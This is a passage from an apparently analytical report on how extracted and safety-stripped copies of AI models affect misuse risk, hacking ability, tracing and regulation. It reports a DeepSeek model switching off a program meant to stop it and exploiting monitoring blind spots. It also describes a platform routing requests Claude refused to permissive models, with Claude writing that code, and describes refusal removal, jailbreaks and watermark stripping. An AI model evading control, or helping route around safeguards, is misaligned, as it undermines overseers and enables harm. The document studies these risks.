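In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it was still behind the leading models. Counting a single success is a generous standard, but an attacker who can easily retry may need only one.

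GLM-5.3's refusals were less of an obstacle to misuse than its limited ability. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and none of these techniques worked against the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Users therefore have little need to make a copy with the safeguards removed.

It is much less clear how much of GLM-5.3's ability came from extraction. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) uses Zhipu as its example of a company that distilled hacking skills from American models, but several facts complicate the example:

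- Zhipu also had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, as Axios reported. Practice of this kind can improve a model without any original to imitate.
- GLM-5.3's predecessor was already strong. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's centre for testing AI models, put GLM-5.2's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 can therefore have had little left to teach its successor about hacking, which fits Anthropic's account of it as mainly a grader.
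- Zhipu's own description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to further training of the same base model, and says its scores for exploiting flaws more than doubled. Both the practice and any training on the harvest fall under that heading.

Zhipu also describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company had expected. That description is hard to reconcile with Axios's report that Zhipu trained the model specifically to find flaws, and even harder to reconcile with a campaign to collect hacking solutions from other models. Zhipu may not have expected the ability to develop so quickly, but it must have expected the model to get better at hacking.

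GLM-5.3 therefore shows that a laboratory that uses extraction can release a model with serious hacking ability and weak safeguards. The case doesn't show what GLM-5.3 could have done without the American models' answers. Kaunismaa and colleagues ran the controls that this case lacks, but their copies were older, smaller and trained for chemistry.

### Worst-case tests before release

A developer can find out what its model could do without safety training by removing that training and testing the result. OpenAI did so before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which goes well beyond removing its refusals. This is the right test here because a model that has only lost its refusals may do badly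 on dangerous tasks that it could soon learn.

The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it raised the best available ability in biology at most slightly. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's researchers knew the model and had plenty of computing power, so few outsiders could have done better with the same tools. But OpenAI ran the test on its own product and judged the result against its own thresholds. Few other developers have reported such a test. Zhipu did hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios, but Fasano and colleagues got around those controls easily, which suggests that the delay achieved little.

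Worst-case tests also go out of date. In the chemistry experiments, the same Llama model became more dangerous when trained on answers from each new generation of originals. A developer can test an open-weight model by training it on the best answers available today, but someone may train it next year on answers from a much stronger original. Kaunismaa and colleagues therefore advise developers to allow for future originals when they test a model before release. That would mean leaving a margin below any danger threshold, and the chemistry results give some idea of its size. The share of the gap that Llama recovered nearly doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, which were released less than a year apart.

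## Why a copy is harder to police than the original

The original's developer can tighten its filters, close accounts or switch the model off, but it can do none of this to a copy. Whether anyone else can do so depends mainly on whether the copier keeps the copy private, sells access to it as a hosted service, or releases the weights for anyone to download.

### The controls one by one

| Control | Original | Copy kept private | Copy offered as a hosted service | Copy released as open weights |
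|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | The provider checks every request and answer | Only if the copier wants them | The host can check every request and answer | Each user decides whether to have any |
| Logging | The provider can record all traffic | Only the copier has records | The host can record all traffic | No central record of use exists |
| Account bans | The provider can close accounts, though offenders return | There are no outside accounts to close | The host can close accounts | A downloaded file needs no account |
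| Identity checks | The provider can check customers | The copier chooses who uses it | The host can check customers | A hosting site can check who downloads the file, but not who gets it from them |
| Repairs after a flaw is found | One change protects against all users at once | The copier decides | One change protects against all users at once | Developers can publish a new version, but old downloads stay as they were |
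| Withdrawal | The provider can switch the model off | The copier has to delete it, or the authorities seize it | The host can close the service | Sites can delete their files, but nobody can recall downloads |

A hosted copy is about as easy to police as the original. The company that serves it sees every request and is usually an identifiable business with a bank account, subject to government orders. But the company may not want to police how the model is used. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) describes a commercial service that commissioned a model with its refusals removed and sells access to it. Other people have since published 73 repackaged versions of that model, so the service no longer controls who uses it.

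Intermediaries weaken the controls on any hosted model, including the original. When Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude, Anthropic's filters could still act on the requests, but the accounts belonged to the intermediary, not to the people who made the requests.

Outsiders may not know that a private copy exists. One group that Anthropic banned for building military software with Claude was also running another model on its own internal network. Anthropic doesn't say that this model was a copy, but Anthropic could not cut off the group's access to it.

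Copies are hardest to police when their weights have been released. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as ones that people can change at will, use without oversight and "spread irreversibly on the web". A recall would fail even if almost everyone complied. If 100 people have downloaded a copy and each independently has a 95% chance of deleting it on request, the chance that all 100 delete it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Releasing a repaired version has a similar problem, because people who want to exploit the flaw have a reason to keep the old one. The only safeguards that stay with a released copy are those inside its weights, and those designed to resist tampering have mostly failed under longer training.

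A copy can also be available both as a hosted service and as downloadable weights. Zhipu offers GLM-5.3 both ways, so a customer it bans can download the model instead. The controls on the hosted version therefore mostly affect people who lack the hardware to run the model themselves.

### A platform that sent refused requests elsewhere

Even when an original model's controls work, a user who meets a refusal can try another model. Anthropic reported such a case in September 2026. A platform gave dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists, access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request connected with the platform. The company investigated and found that the platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the sensitive requests Claude would refuse.

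Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days. The developers then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude normally rejects did not reach it. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the developers presented the work as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. The researchers also kept using Claude to edit their documents.

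The case shows that users can combine models, using a strong, safeguarded model for the requests it answers and more permissive models for those it refuses. It is not evidence about extraction, because Anthropic doesn't describe the more permissive models as copies of Claude. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the researchers intended harm, or report how useful the other models' answers were.

How much they lose by this depends on their alternatives. In another case in the same report, Anthropic's filters confined a researcher to its weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited, mainly clerical help. A copy that was nearly as good as the original and refused nothing would remove that disadvantage.

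### Tracing a copy to its original

Even if nobody can recall a copy, someone might be able to establish where it came from. One method uses a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that the provider adds to its model's answers. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding words determine how the vocabulary is split in two at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check whether the favoured words make up more than the roughly half expected in unmarked text.

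A model trained on watermarked answers picks up a faint trace of the watermark. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues could detect this trace even when only 5% of the text used to fine-tune the model was watermarked. A model that had not been trained on watermarked text would produce such strong evidence less than once in 100,000 tests.

A faint preference is detectable because the tester can collect as much text from the copy as needed. If g of T words are favoured ones, the usual score is

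z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Suppose a copy chooses favoured words 52% of the time. In 1,000 words, z is about 1.3, which roughly one innocent model in ten would reach by chance. In 10,000 words, z is 4, which about one in 30,000 would reach. (This treats each word as independent of the others, which is only approximately true.)

However, Pan, Liu and colleagues later found, in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), that a copier who expects a watermark could remove it from the copy and still keep what the copy had learned from the original. Detection also requires the provider to have been watermarking its answers when the copier collected them. Even a detected watermark shows only that marked text was in the training data, not how it got there. Users post chatbot conversations online, and a developer could train on those without querying the original.

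A *behavioural fingerprint* needs no preparation by the provider. The tester gives two models the same prompts and checks whether their outputs are more alike than those of unrelated models. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), tried this on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. Between 5% and 10% of the models they identified as derived from another were not, and they missed 10% to 20% of those that were.

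Those models were made by changing another model's weights, as in fine-tuning. The test would therefore be best at identifying the model a copier started from. It is harder to identify the original model whose answers the copier collected. Jahan and Sun proposed a detector to do this alongside their medical experiment. It combines watermarks, patterns of refusal and fingerprints based on the meaning of answers, and they call it effective. But a fingerprint based only on one of their measures of meaning would have pointed to the untrained starting model instead of the copy.

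A test for copied models can have a low error rate and still raise too many false alarms when used to search a whole hosting site. By June 2024, Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, held more than 700,000 language models. If nearly all of them were not copies, a test with a false alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag about 7,000, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 would wrongly flag about 7.

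Even a perfect test for copying could only give the original's developer grounds to close the accounts used to extract the model, sue, or ask for sanctions. It would not stop the copier, or anyone who had downloaded the copy, from using it. The test also needs answers from the suspected copy, which a copier who keeps it private won't supply.

### Legal responsibility for a modified copy

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, roughly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the market. A person who modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only in exceptional circumstances. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, that means using more than a third of the computing power used to train the model they modified. For a copy, this threshold is based on the model the copier started from, not the original they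 queried.

The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked* that the test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

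These thresholds are high for a copier. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to weights times tokens, so if a starting model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, a copier who trained all its weights would cross the one-third threshold after about 5 trillion. Training once on all the tokens from Alibaba's campaign against Claude, at most 3.8 trillion by Lambert's rate, would stay below that threshold. A large laboratory could still cross it with a long course of reinforcement learning.

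The lower fallback threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is easier to cross. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so a copier training a model with 70 billion weights would reach the threshold after about 80 billion tokens. A large laboratory could easily train on that much data, but it is far more than the 1,000 reasoning traces used to produce s1.

Removing refusals takes so little computing power that the person who does it will almost never become a provider under the one-third rule, however much riskier the model becomes. The starting model's provider keeps its duties for the version it released, but it didn't make the change and may never hear of it. Nobody, then, can end up with a provider's duties for a dangerous model. This gap mainly concerns smaller copiers and people who alter a released copy, because a laboratory that trains its own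 base model and sells the finished copy in the EU is a provider anyway.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on the largest AI developers. Under the amended RAISE Act, a *frontier developer* is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a *large frontier developer* also has annual revenue above $500 million, and only large frontier developers must publish safety protocols (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). California uses the same revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that a developer qualifies as a frontier developer once it has begun training such a model.

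By the same rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion weights would have to train on about 240 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations. On a plain reading, small developers who make copies have no large-developer duties under either law, and people who only download and use a copy are not frontier developers. Alibaba has more than enough revenue, so its position would depend on the computing power used to train its models and on whether either state could enforce its law against a Chinese company.

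An alert on the legal site JD Supra describes a version of New York's RAISE Act that counted a model as a frontier model if it was distilled from one, or from one's outputs, at a computing cost above $5 million. The amended law's definition, as given by Pozza and colleagues, has only the 10²⁶ figure. Even the $5 million clause would not have covered a copy like Jahan and Sun's, which cost about $12.

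Regardless of these rules, ordinary criminal law applies to anyone who commits a crime with a model, whether it is a copy or the original. But that law is usually enforced only after the harm, or an attempt at it, is discovered.

### Public sites and models without refusals

Anyone can already download thousands of models that refuse few requests. Three recent counts for Hugging Face give a rough idea of the scale, though they measure different things.

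| Count by | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | to March 2025 | 11,598 | Models without effective safeguards, including some that never had refusal training |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged versions | Models whose refusals someone deliberately removed |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | over 6,500 | Models whose tags advertise that they are uncensored |

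In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) traced which models derived from others already known to lack safeguards. About three quarters of the models they found were compressed versions of other models. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, was Mistral's first base model, from which nobody had removed any safeguards. A sample of these models complied with 69% of harmful requests, compared with 23% for ordinary models, so many of them still refused fairly often.

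10a Labs' definition is closer to a stripped copy, but its figures depend on a language model that sorted the candidates, and nobody measured how often the model was wrong. People published about 89 newly stripped models a month before November 2025, when a new tool automated the removal of refusals, and about 338 a month afterwards.

According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on these models only when users report them. It had labelled just 16.5% of the models they found as not for all audiences. A third of the models had also spread to five other sites.

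Hugging Face's policy forbids models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for any of those things. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had stripped of refusals and advertised for cyberattacks. Another stripped version from the same uploader stayed up, as did models that other people openly marketed for offensive hacking. The company didn't answer questions about the difference.

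If Anthropic is right that Zhipu collected hacking skills from American models for GLM-5.3, the deleted file contained copied skills and had its refusals removed. Two versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals could have nearly the same abilities but different descriptions, so a site whose rule depends on what a model is designed for can end up treating equally dangerous files differently.

Deleting a model also leaves any repackaged versions in place. People compress stripped models to run on ordinary computers and publish the results under their own accounts, an average of 2.4 times per model in 10a Labs' data. 10a Labs concluded that removing the first version does little to reduce supply. However, one producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the repackaged versions, which leaves an average of fewer than two for each of the other models. 10a Labs also inferred from the number of versions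 that models persist, and did not report how many stayed available after a takedown.

Users can also save models before a site deletes them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when Civitai, a site for image models, announced a ban on models that depict real people, its users organised to download them and upload them to Hugging Face. Language model files are just as easy to move.

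### American companies' use of Chinese models

Lawful users can also lose track of where a model came from. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China had begun the investigation in April with letters to companies including Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also looked at Airbnb and DoorDash. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

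The chairs found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Much of this use is hard to track because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing the model later can take months. The chairs compare these models to the Chinese network equipment that American carriers bought for years before Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove it.

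They also wrote that much of China's apparent progress is based on abilities extracted from American models. If so, many Chinese models are copies to some degree, but how much extraction has contributed is still disputed. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which announces the findings, covers unauthorised distillation as only one of several subjects, along with how companies acquire the models and whether America offers a good enough alternative.

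The committee chairs are mainly worried about dependence on China, which is a different problem from misuse. A company that runs a Chinese model to answer customers has no wish to hide it from the authorities, and all three firms gave the committees documents and briefings when asked. The chairs' recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running" could work for businesses like these, but they would do little about someone who wants to use a copy stripped of its safety training for a crime and does not intend to disclose it.

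For that person, what matters more is the chairs' remark that anyone can strip GLM-5.3's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. This costs far more than stripping a small model, but an organised criminal group could easily afford it.

### Hosting sites, cloud providers and computing power

The third premise, that nobody can police a copy once it exists, is too strong if the companies that store and run models can do some of it. There is good evidence that hosting sites could do more. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions that 10a Labs counted. One of those accounts, which produced 936 versions, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models. A site would remove far more models by acting against a few such accounts than by going after the 1,055 or more people who strip models, most of whom have published only one.

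Convenience also affects use. The number of applications built on stripped models began rising quickly in mid-2025, several months before the jump in production. 10a Labs links the rise to a second site that made such models easy to install. If people build on whatever is easiest to install, making stripped models harder to find should reduce casual misuse, even if every file survives somewhere. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, similarly told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that distributing the result to everybody is different.

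Other companies can pressure hosts. Payment processors pushed Civitai into its ban, although the files then moved elsewhere. Such pressure works best on businesses that need customers' money, so it is weaker against a site that gives files away.

Restricting access to computing power works better against large copies than small ones. With each weight compressed to half a byte, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, so it needs at least seven of the 80-gigabyte processors common in data centres. Most people would have to rent that hardware, and a cloud provider knows who is paying and can cut them off. About 41% of the stripped models in 10a Labs' data have between 3 and 8 billion weights, so people can run them without renting hardware, but these models are among the least capable.

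A cloud provider is still much less able to catch misuse than the original's developer, which can monitor the requests sent to its own service. The provider rents out machines and doesn't normally read what customers type into the models they run there. It could check customers' identities and respond to a complaint from the police, but it would rarely be the first to notice the misuse.

Hosting sites and cloud providers can make released copies harder to find, and the largest copies harder to run. They have much less influence over someone who keeps a copy private and runs it on their own hardware. Large laboratories and some governments have the hardware to do this. The International AI Safety Report notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is with highly motivated malicious actors. Obstacles at hosting sites and cloud providers would mostly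 stop the users who lack skill or motive.

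## How much misuse risk copies add

Whether a copy adds to the risk of misuse depends on what a wrongdoer could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of an open model as how much it raises the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The paper's framework also accounts for existing defences and how easily defenders could adapt. The paper concluded that research at the time could not establish how large the marginal risk was for cyberattacks or biological weapons, among other threats.

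For one copy and one kind of attack, the comparison is roughly

added harm = n × (p₁ − p₀) × h

Here n is the number of people who would try the attack, p₁ is their chance of success with the copy, p₀ is their chance with the best alternative, and h is the harm from one success. Suppose 1,000 people would try, and 4% would succeed with the copy and 3% with the best alternative. The copy adds ten successful attacks. If the alternative improves until 4% succeed with it too, the copy adds none, although it is as dangerous as before. The formula holds n fixed, but a cheap, convenient copy could raise n by tempting more people to try.

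The alternative to a copy may be an ordinary open-weight model, the original model, or no AI. People with training can often manage without AI. In Kaunismaa and colleagues' study, published chemistry procedures scored well above Claude's answers on harmless tasks. Beginners rely more on a model, so their p₀ depends mainly on which other models they can get.

### Models anyone can already download

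Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from Moonshot, on three new *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into without human help (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published 8 December 2026). K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one small corporate network, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into AISI's most difficult network, though two newer OpenAI models had. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to alter it first.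 Each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so the scores don't show that either model could get into a well-defended company.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that in October a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions. The model could still switch off a program designed to stop it, exploit blind spots in its monitoring, and obey deceptive instructions on long tasks. Only the last of these faults is very relevant to criminal misuse, because the others concern whether an operator can control the model.

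Tests from the summer gave less cause for concern about hacking with open-weight models. In July, the UK's AISI and CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3 (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In 41 tasks on building attacks from known flaws, it never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most severe outcome. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in an average of 20 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took this as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models may exceed the threat. That reading was reasonable in August but is much harder to defend after K3.1 Pro. However, the tests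 of K3 and K3.1 Pro measure different skills, so K3.1 Pro might still be weak at the task on which K3 did badly.

Two evaluators reached different conclusions about refusals by Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June. CAISI found that it refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests, even with a publicly known jailbreak, but never refused during ten long tasks on building working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

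Prompt wording probably explains much of the difference. GLM-5.2 seems to react more to a stated bad intention than to a dangerous task, and a criminal doesn't need to state one. The biology results are less conclusive, because CAISI graded answers for compliance and detail but did not check whether they were correct.

In König and colleagues' distillation experiments, the Qwen model refused harmful requests more reliably until the researchers suppressed its refusals. Anyone with the weights can do the same, so differences in refusals between open-weight models matter mostly for casual users.

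Price also affects how many people attempt attacks. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

People can already use free models that are strong, cheap to run and will help with hacking. A new copy therefore adds little marginal risk of hacking, as Kapoor and colleagues define it, unless it is clearly better than K3.1 Pro.

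One problem with this argument is that the free models come from laboratories that Anthropic accuses of extraction. Suppose three laboratories each publish a model that scores 60 on some dangerous task, and each would have reached only 50 without extraction. Removing one model would still leave two at 60, but removing extraction would leave all three at 50. One more copy can therefore add no risk even when extraction as a practice adds a good deal. A policy on extraction should consider the risk added by the whole practice, which depends on the disputed question of how much Chinese progress owes to American models.

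Researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Zhipu did not respond. If Graphistry is right, the copy was much worse at hacking than the originals. On CAISI's test of building attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

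### Who extracts and who misuses

Most organisations that can extract a model at scale don't need anyone else to supply a copy with its safety training removed. The campaigns against Claude took thousands of fraudulent accounts and millions of exchanges, and Anthropic found a single reseller network running more than 20,000 accounts at once. A laboratory that can arrange this and then train a large model on the results holds its own weights and decides what the model will refuse. An individual who wants help with a cyberattack can't run an extraction campaign of this size or train a large model on the results.

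A government is in much the same position as the laboratory. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a DeepSeek-based system. For such customers, it hardly matters whether a copy inherits Claude's refusals, because a developer can train a military model to do what the military wants. Extraction adds to this risk only by transferring ability.

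Misuse by individuals and criminal groups also depends on the laboratory publishing the copy's weights. Anthropic wrote in February that open release "multiplies" the risk because the abilities then spread beyond any single government's control. Just Security makes the same argument about hackers, propagandists and people seeking chemical or biological weapons, but concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a given extraction campaign transfers.

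Their case is strongest when it doesn't rely on copies being unusually bad at refusing. An American developer spends heavily on building a model and controlling who can use it for what. A laboratory that pays for neither can make part of the model's ability permanently available to everyone. Moonshot could be an example. By Anthropic's account, it ran one of the largest extraction campaigns against Claude in mid-2026. In November it published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests and refused nothing. The timing is consistent with copying, but it doesn't show that K3.1 Pro got its hacking ability from Claude's answers.

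If the laboratories stopped publishing weights, individuals could still gain access to copies in other ways. A company could sell access to a copy with weak safeguards, as Zhipu does with GLM-5.3, or thieves could steal the file. According to CNAS, once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, other developers can also freely distil from that developer's model. They would then need no access to the original and would not have to get past its defences. But a hosted service can ban customers and repair its filters, theft is difficult, and each further round of copying loses some ability.

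Most of the argument about misuse by individuals therefore depends on the developer choosing to publish the model's weights. Axios reported a two-week delay in the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and Zhipu could presumably have extended it or never released them. Publishing the weights would also carry the same risk if the laboratory had built the model entirely from its own work.

### Small, specialised copies

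Small copies are an exception to this split, because many people can afford to make one as cheap as Jahan and Sun's medical copy. Small copies also don't require millions of exchanges. Anthropic lists massive volume among the main signs of extraction, so extraction on a small scale is less likely to be noticed.

In their chemistry study, Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much each copy improved on its own starting model. This is the right test of whether the training worked, but measuring marginal risk requires comparing the copy with the best model the copier could otherwise have downloaded.

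The two can differ a lot. Suppose, with invented scores, that an old starting model gets 2.0, a copy built on it gets 3.0, and the best open-weight model now available gets 3.5. The copy adds nothing. But the copier could start again from the better model. If the original scores 5.0 and training closes 40% of the gap, the new copy scores

3.5 + 0.4 × (5.0 − 3.5) = 4.1

and adds 0.6. Small copies keep adding something as long as there is a gap left to close, and they add less as open-weight models catch up.

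It is unknown whether 40% is realistic for a starting model from late 2026. The chemistry study used older models, and a newer one may already contain most of the information that harmless answers could add. The copier also needs some expertise to choose useful questions in a hazardous field and recognise bad answers, and people with that expertise need less help from any model.

A small copy is a poor substitute for K3.1 Pro in hacking, because breaking into a network takes long chains of decisions that small models handle badly. Concern about small copies is more justified in fields where a few pieces of specialist knowledge make a large difference and published open-weight models are still weak.

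### The time defenders lose

Copying could bring open-weight models to a given level of ability sooner, even if they would reach it anyway. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. Its two reports give these comparisons for hacking.

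| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | A 32-step attack on one simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | New simulated networks | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months, to the release of the weights |

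AISI's overall estimate of the gap in July was 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, and in December it judged that the gap had broadly held. It has fewer results from simulated networks than from the separate tasks, so it considers them weaker evidence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

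Take a lag of 5 months, and suppose that it would have been 7 months without copying. The 2-month reduction is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. Defenders then lose 2 of the 7 months they would have had. What this costs them depends on how they would have used the time. If they fix a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month, the share still vulnerable when the open-weight model arrives is

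0.9⁵ ≈ 59% instead of 0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

If copying saves only two weeks, the figures are 59% and 56%. Either way, the loss recurs with each new generation of models because each advance reaches attackers early, but it doesn't accumulate.

The lag has narrowed recently as extraction campaigns have grown, but better reinforcement learning would also narrow it, so the narrowing does not measure how much extraction contributes. CNAS, which considers extraction a serious threat, accepts that differences between American and Chinese models cannot establish its contribution either, because a laboratory's decisions about where to spend its resources would produce the same differences.

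*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that training on a leading model's outputs gives a new model an excellent start in reasoning, but argues that Chinese laboratories would not be greatly hampered if the practice stopped. CNAS replies to doubts of this kind by arguing that these companies compete in a ruthless market, so extraction would be "a remarkable strategic error" if it did not benefit them. That is a good reason to think extraction helps them, but a weaker reason to think it saves much time, because a company might also use it to reach the same point on the same date for less money.

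Published models also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI says this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The calculation above partly supports Papadatos's view, since many defenders could already use the closed models during the lag. But it may understate the value of open-weight models to defenders who can't get access to closed ones, or whose requests the filters block.

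### Documented crimes

Much of the documented misuse involves original models. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed prompts that the security group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes six months of cyber operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and politically motivated individuals used Claude. Closed models can also be jailbroken. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though developers can repair those flaws once they know of them.

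So p₀, the chance of success without the copy, is well above zero for someone willing to misuse the original. But there is demand for an easier option. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found Luciferus, a service without refusals, for sale by subscription on a hacking forum. The sellers offer it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT and Claude, which suggests that some criminals find jailbreaking enough of a nuisance to pay to avoid it. Sophos warns in *Devil's advocate?* that such services lower the technical barrier to cybercrime. The advertisement is evidence of a market for these services, but it doesn't show that any particular attack used one.

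The security firm SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware groups, INC and The Gentlemen. The servers held AI chats alongside stolen credentials and 46 builds of the software that locks victims' files (Ahmed, 2026, *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages*). Unlike the forum advertisement, this ties AI use to working criminals, but AI use alone does not show that they used a copied model.

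The organisation Tech Against Terrorism used a benchmark to compare how readily closed and open-weight models help terrorists, and how useful that help is. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* says the pilot results were generally poor, with almost no guardrails on open-weight models whose refusals had been removed. The benchmark doesn't measure how often terrorists ask models for help.

No crime appears to have been publicly traced to a stripped copy of an extracted model. This is only weak evidence that such crimes don't happen, because providers keep records of how people use the originals, but no outsider sees what a criminal does with a private model. Talos chose to study attackers who used cloud-based tools, so its logs can't be used to estimate how many others run their own models. An investigator would have to recover the model, show that somebody had trained it on the original's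 answers, and show that the crime depended on what it had learned from them. For a crime committed with GLM-5.3, even showing that it was trained on the original's answers would be hard. The accounts above also mostly concern hacking, and the pattern may be different for fraud or abuse imagery.

### Competing priorities and commercial motives

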